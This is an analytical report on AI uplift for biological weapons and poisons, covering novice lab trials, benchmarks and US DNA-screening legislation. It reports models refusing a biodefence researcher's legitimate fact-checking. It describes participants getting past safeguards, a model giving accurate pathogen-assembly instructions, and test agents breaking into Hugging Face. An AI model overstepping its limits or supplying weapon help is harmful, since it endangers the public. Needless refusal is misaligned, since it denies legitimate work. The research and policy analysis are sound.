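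Safeguards on commercial chatbots still matter, because running a large model privately takes money and some skill, and the best commercial models may be more helpful. But well-funded groups have more reason to use a private model and are more able to run one. Safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini therefore probably do more to stop careless poisoners than to stop the organised attackers for whom developers set their highest thresholds.

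## How biosecurity researchers judged the danger

Coverage of the Journal's report included a warning from Hamza Chaudhry, who leads national security policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI could cause large-scale disasters. According to that coverage, Chaudhry thinks AI could help an individual who knows some biology plan an attack and get the materials. He thinks it could also help a terrorist organisation with its own specialists work out why an experiment had failed and do better next time. Both would know more than the people with high-school biology whom OpenAI's employees had in mind. It is unclear from the coverage whether Chaudhry had read any of the ChatGPT exchanges or was talking about AI in general.

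Pearl, a journalist rather than a biosecurity specialist, was more sceptical. Pearl writes that most of the sinister help chatbots have allegedly given so far amounts to general advice and encouragement. In one case, members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, then used them in an attack. Pearl thinks a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too. That may be right, but they apparently asked the chatbot, presumably because it was easier.

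The physician Céline Gounder (2026) wrote in *Anthropic report* of being "very, very worried" after Anthropic disclosed its five biology cases in September. Gounder complained that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and that there were no legal guardrails.

### The dispute over expertise

Some researchers are alarmed that chatbots could give beginners the guidance they lack. Anyone can find papers about viruses, but a beginner may not know which paper matters, which steps it leaves out, or what to do when the first attempt fails. An expert could explain all this, but few would help a stranger make a weapon. A chatbot can tailor its explanation to the user and answer follow-up questions for hours.

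Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who gave the New York Times his chats, tried to show officials the danger in 2023. According to Dance, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. The demonstration showed that a chatbot could already produce a correct plan, but not that a beginner could follow it, because Esvelt could tell good instructions from bad ones and stopped before the assembly.

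Sceptics think the real barrier is assembling a virus. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who used to work in a Defense Department laboratory. Palacios compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourselfer could take one apart and put it back together. On this view, much of the information is already public, and attackers lack equipment, specialised knowledge and repeated practice at the bench, little of which a chatbot provides.

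The argument from practice relies on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They write for SecureBio, the nonprofit that tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that about 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, a biological engineering contest, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

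Jia and colleagues therefore accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to harm requires only basic lab skills. If they are right, Palacios's comparison with a watch is misleading. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing which route the researchers mean, and the researchers have good reason not to publish that.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make a similar argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, an American research institute. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows how far a determined amateur can get. But it happened years before ChatGPT, so it also supports the sceptics' point that such people could already find the information they needed.

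Researchers disagree mainly about beginners, the people OpenAI's High rating is about, and less about people with training. Palacios, too, thinks AI could become far more dangerous in trained hands. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a high-security American laboratory, told the Times that experienced attackers struggle less with making a virus than with turning it into a weapon. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the attack concepts AI had produced "remarkably creative and realistic".

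### Esvelt's proposal

Esvelt wants AI companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users. This goes further than the trusted access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly cover the more dangerous laboratory work. He argues that the companies can't fix a problem unless an expert has warned them about it. If nobody can list every dangerous question in advance, it is safer to restrict whole subjects than to block individual answers as experts discover them.

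This argument is good for subjects that few people outside a laboratory need, such as troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses, because approved virologists lose little and other people probably have no use for the information. It is much weaker for toxins and infections in general, because ordinary users need those answers and attackers can find most of them in a textbook.

Some specialists say the current limits get in the way of their work. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner finished the job by rereading the paper. Turner works at the University of Virginia and has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, so approval should be easy to get. Esvelt's scheme might even help researchers like Turner, as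 long as approval is quick and switches off the refusals.

### Tests of what models know

A result from the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical problems in virology experiments, did most to raise concern. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists, who answered questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That model predates the upgrade that preceded the Journal's queries, and current models do better still. On a similar set of questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, compared with 42% for o3.

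The test compared a model with experts, so it can't show how much the model would help anyone. Experts get only about 22% of the questions right, so o3 could beat nearly all the experts while getting more than half the questions wrong. A beginner probably wouldn't notice the wrong answers, though a virologist might.

Brent and McKelvey held long dialogues with three models from 2024, ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. This is reasonable evidence that the knowledge was available from chatbots before o3. But their conclusion needs more support, because they asked the questions and judged the answers themselves, and did not compare beginners who had a chatbot with beginners who didn't.

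OpenAI's early study with GPT-4 included a comparison group. Experts and students both wrote slightly more accurate answers with the model, but the gains were too small to rule out chance. Two much more informative studies appeared in February 2026.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments hard problems to solve on a computer. The researchers worked mainly at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those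 with AI could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a right answer rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5, while accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

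On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. The comparison with experts may overstate how well the novices did, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens but not on one about molecular biology. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices got much less from the models than the models could provide.

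The one exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology problem for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that explained the underlying method. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI 53%, which is no real difference. The researchers suspect that handing over the paper removed the work of finding it. If so, the result supports both the sceptics' point that the information was public and their opponents' point that a chatbot helps by finding it. Some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence.

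Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But they measured only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is a weaker finding. Many of the tasks were also ordinary biology test questions, and there is less reason for a model to refuse those than a request for a weapon.

### Novices in a laboratory

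Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, tested how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, four hours a day, on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the experiment isn't known to cause disease.

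The study mainly measured how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) did so. Blocked answers are unlikely to explain why the AI group did no better, because the models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

The study found signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. People with AI also got further through most of the procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes the results as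 giving some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems fair.

The trial found no large effect, but with nine successes in total, it could not have reliably detected a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, an experiment like this would have had only about a 36% chance of showing it. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed.

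Other people were also too optimistic about the novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecast for how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
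|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, although they know the most about this work. The groups were small, so this could partly be chance, but people who have done something for years tend to forget how hard it was at first.

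The experts who called some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate" may have been right, but accuracy doesn't measure uplift. Active Site's novices could use o3, the model that had beaten 94% of virologists, and they still finished no more often than people with a search engine. An expert who reads a transcript fills in whatever is missing, so the expert's verdict can't show where a beginner would get stuck.

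The trial doesn't fully support the sceptics either. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that basic lab skills are easier to learn than people assume. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, so public videos may already teach much of what people once needed a mentor to learn.

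The success rates are also hard to apply to a real attack. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain materials or avoid attention, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But a real attacker could work for more than eight weeks and get help from other people.

After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a catastrophic disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. This suggests that hardly any of them thought the danger depended mainly on what novices could do with the chatbots of 2025.

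### Why newer models might give a different result

The trial is a fairly good guide to the models people were using when the Journal's queries began. Participants had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. But OpenAI has since gone through several releases to reach GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has gone from Claude Opus 4 to Fable 5.2. Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, gave significant uplift in Anthropic's own tests.

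*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the trial, gives a more specific reason to expect a change. The researchers and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a planning step in the DNA task that people can do entirely on a computer, where a chatbot ought to be most useful.

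In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials had asked for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. So the lab success rate for people with a workable plan could have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original figures implied. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so better plans might not have helped the others as much.

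This changes what the null result means. The models often gave wrong advice, so a better chatbot could make more difference than it would if poor laboratory technique had caused most of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and they think future studies could find more uplift. The forecasters, who made their predictions before this reanalysis, expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts now look too low, though inexperienced people may still struggle to carry out better advice in a real laboratory.

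Recent tests of newer models don't settle the question, because most of them again have no human participants. On 6 November OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory problems in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The problems involve interpreting raw experimental data, which novices in the trial had to do alone or with a model's help. Higher scores therefore make uplift more plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

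Models may also come to do more of the work themselves. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents can take the first steps in operating specialised biology software, which could lower the expertise needed to use it. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a laboratory called AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built that laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. An attacker would need access to such a laboratory, so for now the automation changes the kind of help an attacker needs more than it removes the need for help.

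The next step would be to repeat the trial with current models. In METR's article, a co-author of the trial proposes running such studies about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, a small sum for the companies involved, but it took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way. The co-author also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Waiting for a trial is riskiest with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

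### People who already have training

Chaudhry's warning about terrorist organisations is harder to test. The closest evidence is the Virology Capabilities Test, because its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and Chaudhry described help with that kind of problem. A trained person can also make much better use of the answers by discarding the bad ones and asking more precise questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why AI sped up the work of professional scientists in other studies but helped the novices in their own study so little.

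None of this shows how much a hostile team would gain. METR considers studies of expert teams substantially harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Such a study could also produce dangerous results. Nobody should run a realistic test of the problem Kuhn described, turning a virus into a weapon. Governments and companies will therefore probably have to make decisions about the most capable attackers on weaker evidence than they have about beginners.

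### Poisons

OpenAI said that most of the queries in the Journal's report were about poisons, but hardly any of this research is. The laboratory trial modelled the production of a virus, and the computer study dealt mainly with virology and molecular biology. The trial's null result therefore offers no reassurance about people who ask ChatGPT for a poison.

There are good reasons to expect a different answer for poisons. A virus has to be assembled correctly and grown in living cells, and a small mistake can ruin weeks of work. A poison doesn't have to replicate, and people can buy some poisons as finished products. Palacios's point about the Swiss watch applies much less to poisons, because a beginner may have fewer steps to get wrong. The Norwegian bomb-maker's work was also chemistry, so that case is more relevant to poisons than to viruses.

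Skill still matters for some of them. The suspect in the Gujarat ricin case was a doctor whom police arrested before any attack, so the case can't show whether the chatbots made a difference or whether someone without medical training would have got as far.

Uplift is also harder to detect for easier attacks. Pearl's argument about books is strongest for these attacks, because an hour in a library might be enough, but it assumes that the person would spend the hour. Someone who is furious with their family may not look for a book, and a chatbot that answers within a minute could give them the information before they calm down. Uplift studies don't measure this effect because their participants have agreed to keep trying and are paid for their time.

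Researchers could learn a lot about this without making anything toxic. They could give volunteers, with and without a chatbot, a short time to describe how a poisoning might happen, then have toxicologists grade the descriptions in private. Letting volunteers quit at any time would show whether AI makes people more likely to persist. The experiment would cost much less than eight weeks in a laboratory and be closer to what most of the users in the Journal's report were asking about.

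## What lawmakers did and what developers asked of them

The Journal's report led to no known formal inquiry, and no member of Congress, state official or regulator is known to have cited it by name. British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI draws on the Journal's separate coverage of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Lawmakers wrote to OpenAI several times in the seven weeks after the report, but about a different failure. On 21 July 2026, four days before the Journal published, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had got onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face.

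### The letters to OpenAI

On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published. They were concerned about hacking when they raised the limits of "security guardrails intended to prevent the misuse of AI models". They don't mention biology, although they were evidently following the news about OpenAI, since they cite a Reuters article dated 25 July, the day of the Journal's report.

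On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent Altman 23 questions, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published. None is about biology, chemistry or what ChatGPT tells its users, but some could usefully have been asked about the Journal's findings too. The members asked how OpenAI had classified the models involved in the hack under the Preparedness Framework, at what level, on what date and by whom. An answer to the same question about GPT-5 in the fall of 2025 might have settled whether OpenAI downgraded it. The members also asked which internal rules determine when OpenAI must tell the police about an incident and whether staff had followed them, but nobody in Congress is known to have asked that about the user who wanted ricin.

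The September letters were also about the hack. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes a letter about rogue agents, hijacked websites and reported limits on an outside audit. The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the hack and "other incidents of AI models going rogue", according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Hawley's wording is broad, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that answers a user's question about ricin.

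The hack was probably the easier subject for Congress. OpenAI had admitted it, the victim was a known company, and both companies had published accounts of it. The Journal's story relied on unnamed sources and described no attack. But a congressional committee can demand documents that a newspaper can't, including the conversations, the records of the bans and the internal risk ratings.

OpenAI told the senators that it had investigated the hack extensively and published a detailed report on it. It is not known to have published a similar report on the users who asked for poisons and biological weapons.

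### What was already under way

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the federal government order a company to restrict or shut down a dangerous model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, announced it on 23 July, two days before the Journal's report, so it was not a response to that report. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office, ties the bill to the Hugging Face hack.

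The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, made by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, suspend risky uses and shut a model down completely. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Department of Homeland Security could order anything from throttling the model to a full shutdown. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

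The bill would change little for the conversations in the Journal's report. OpenAI had already banned the users, and a poison recipe would not count as catastrophic harm under the bill, just as it does not under the state reporting laws.

Congress had been hearing about AI and biology for months by then. At a House hearing on 17 December 2025, Pannu (2025) testified that language models were getting better at writing code for biology and that researchers wanted to use AI agents to plan experiments.

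Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal on DNA sales, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026, and Cotton's office announced it on 4 February. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, call the bill a first practical step towards fixing a basic problem, the United States' lack of clear and accountable oversight of biological risks.

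In June the heads of several AI companies asked Congress for the same kind of law. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and dozens of specialists in the life sciences and national security signed an open letter. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised it. The signatories wanted Congress to require screening and to make sellers keep records of exactly what they sold, so that investigators could trace the source of an attack.

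They argued that a lack of knowledge has kept most would-be attackers from getting biological weapons, and that AI might change that. The public didn't yet know about the banned users. OpenAI knew about at least some of them, but there is no sign that this influenced Altman's decision to sign.

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation described mandatory screening as "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", and hoped the letter would help the Cotton–Klobuchar bill pass. The letter doesn't seem to have helped much. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when the senators introduced it, according to the U.S. Senate's official record of the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and there is no sign that it had left by December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will expire and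 the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How synthesis screening works

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of dangerous use. A biologist who needs a particular gene often sends its sequence, a long string of letters, to a company that builds the molecule and ships it, rather than extracting the gene from a living thing. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site.

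The most important standard in the American debate is a federal framework revised in September 2024. It grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump later revoked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes what the framework expects of gene synthesis companies. The company compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and fills the order if nothing matches. If something matches, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order. A vaccine laboratory that studies the virus in question would presumably pass. If the company can't resolve its doubts, it reports the order. It also keeps records and checks anyone who wants to buy a benchtop synthesis machine.

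The framework covers pieces of DNA or RNA at least 200 letters long. The minimum drops to 50 letters on 13 October 2026, and from then companies are also asked to look at a customer's orders together instead of one at a time.

Unlike account bans and refusals, screening doesn't depend on any chatbot. A DNA company can stop a suspicious order whether the customer got advice from ChatGPT, an open-weight model that nobody monitors, or a textbook.

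Regulating DNA orders would have done nothing about most of the queries in the Journal's report, if OpenAI is right that most of them concerned poisons. Nobody needs to order DNA to get ricin or an ordinary chemical poison. To use the supply chain to catch the user who asked about ricin, lawmakers would need rules for sellers of chemicals and other raw materials. None of the bills OpenAI backed in September contains such rules.

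Screening is more relevant to the questions about making a pathogen spread through the air or weakening a vaccine's protection, because altering a microbe may require made-to-order genetic material. But it helps only if the attacker buys some. In 2001, anthrax letters sent to two senators and several newsrooms killed five people. The FBI blamed a scientist from an Army biodefence laboratory who already worked with anthrax and had no need to order DNA.

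Some companies also don't screen orders. Others do so voluntarily, and a new federal policy covers federally funded science, but NTI points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that only Congress can close the gap for other buyers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of them to spot dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These would be good results, but some companies would still not screen and others would miss dangerous sequences.

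### California's AB 1864

California passed a screening law, AB 1864, in September with OpenAI's support. The law, written by State Assembly member Marc Berman, makes the 2024 federal framework mandatory for companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California or sell them to customers there.

GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the final text. Companies must now do whatever the framework says they "should" do, and each must post a public statement that it complies. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day a violation continues, or about $1.8 million over a full year. In June the maximum was $1,000 a day.

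They also tied the law to only the September 2024 version of the framework, so a better federal standard won't apply in California until the legislature votes to adopt it. The bill's supporters had described an earlier arrangement under which the state health department could adopt new federal guidelines. Under the final version, companies know exactly what they have to do, but the rules may become outdated in a field that changes this quickly. The stricter 50-letter threshold won't apply under the state law until October 2027.

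The Journal's report could not have prompted the bill, which an Assembly committee had already discussed on 24 March, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). California legislators had also tried to regulate DNA sellers in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the 2021 attempt, partly over how the state would pay for it and partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. The Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1864 discusses AI, but its evidence is o3's score against expert virologists, not anything ChatGPT told a member of the public.

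OpenAI endorsed the bill late. Anthropic was listed as a supporter by 23 June, when the committee had received no timely opposition. OpenAI announced its support on 9 September, 20 days after the Assembly gave the bill final approval by 77 votes to none. By then the bill needed only Governor Newsom's signature. He had vetoed a similar bill before, so the endorsement may have helped, but OpenAI risked little by giving it. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

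Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gives the company's reasons in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He calls screening "an important physical safeguard against AI-enabled biological threats". He also writes that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four California bills it was now supporting, but reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He doesn't say whether AB 1864 was one of those bills, and he doesn't mention the Journal's report.

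### The federal bills OpenAI backed

Six days later OpenAI endorsed three bills in Congress. Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026) reports that the company believes the bills would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat from biological weapons and synthetic viruses. EFE's *OpenAI respalda proyectos de ley en EEUU sobre IA* (2026) adds that they cover defensive technology that AI could help create. OpenAI separately backed one part of a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act.

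| Bill | What it would do | New duties for AI developers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | Create a central source of biological data for researchers | None | Introduced 11 June 2026 |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Set standards that make biological data usable for training AI | None | In a Senate committee since 12 March 2026 |
| SCALE Biology Act | Fund better measurement and technical standards in biology | None | Introduced 21 May 2026, has since advanced |
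| FRONTIER Act | Require independent assessments of leading AI companies' models | Yes | Not law |

The largest of the three biology bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), would have the Department of Energy pay a national laboratory to build a single place where researchers could find biological data, especially government-funded data. The bill would authorise up to $500 million over five years. For security, the laboratory would have to set different levels of access for different kinds of data and limit access for hostile countries, and outside experts would review the system's cybersecurity.

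The other two bills would assign most of the work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would give the institute two years to decide what makes a biological dataset ready for use in AI. The institute would then help other agencies require that format from the larger projects they fund. The SCALE Biology Act would set up a programme in *biometrology*, the science of measuring living things reliably. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 8981, Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026) lists more reliable data, American competitiveness and the safe development of biotechnology among the aims. The office of Representative April McClain Delaney, one of the 29 Democrats who wrote to Altman in August, has announced that the bill advanced.

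None of these bills deals with what a chatbot may tell its users, and it isn't obvious how they would prevent biological attacks. Sensitive data might be safer behind controlled access than scattered across many databases, and better data and measurements could help scientists develop vaccines or detect an outbreak sooner. But the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would also make biological data easier to use for training AI, which might make future models more capable in the area that worries OpenAI. The bills look more like research and industrial policy with some security measures added. They may well be worth having, but OpenAI's description of them is generous.

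The FRONTIER Act is the only one of the four that would impose anything on OpenAI. The company endorsed only parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outside groups to assess AI developers' work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that a revised version of the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and that neither it nor any other major proposal on advanced AI had become law by 4 December.

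### Rules for DNA sellers and rules for models

This record is easy to view cynically. In June the heads of AI companies warned that their technology might help people make biological weapons, then asked Congress to regulate other companies. Mandatory screening costs OpenAI nothing and shifts the last line of defence to companies that had no part in creating the new risk. The three federal biology bills also place no requirements on AI developers and might give them better training data.

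However, the criticism is too harsh on screening. Some of the companies that would have to follow the rules want them, and two makers of synthetic DNA, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed the June letter. A company that already pays to screen its orders has an interest in a law that makes its competitors do the same. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts the industry's support among the reasons that screening has made political progress, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. That risk is a reason to examine the details of a screening law closely rather than to oppose one.

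A country can regulate both DNA synthesis and AI models, and synthesis screening is a problem only if it replaces the other safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), treats general-purpose AI models, biological data, specialised biological AI tools and synthesis screening as separate parts of prevention and makes recommendations for each.

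The September announcements make it harder to accuse OpenAI of wanting only DNA sellers to face regulation. Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules for the few companies that develop the most capable models, including common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. OpenAI wanted Congress to pass them before it adjourned in December. The company also contacted congressional offices to urge this, according to a Punchbowl News report cited in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

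OpenAI called for mandatory national rules but endorsed only parts of the one federal bill that would have bound it. It also had other reasons to call for rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the call to fears that AI could speed up its own development, and to the agents that had gone rogue. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may prefer one national law to different rules in every state.

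Even if Congress had passed everything Lehane asked for, the new laws might not have addressed the Journal's findings. The monitoring rules in the post mainly cover models that act against their developers' wishes, not models that give users too much help. The post mentions biological threats only in connection with AB 1864 and doesn't mention poisons. OpenAI supports federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but Lehane writes that the company is still working out which incidents should count.

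Independent assessments could help more if they covered poisons, which get less attention than pathogens in OpenAI's own tests. A law requiring assessors to check and publish how often a model gives usable instructions for an ordinary poison would probably do more about the conversations in the Journal's report than any rule for DNA sellers could.
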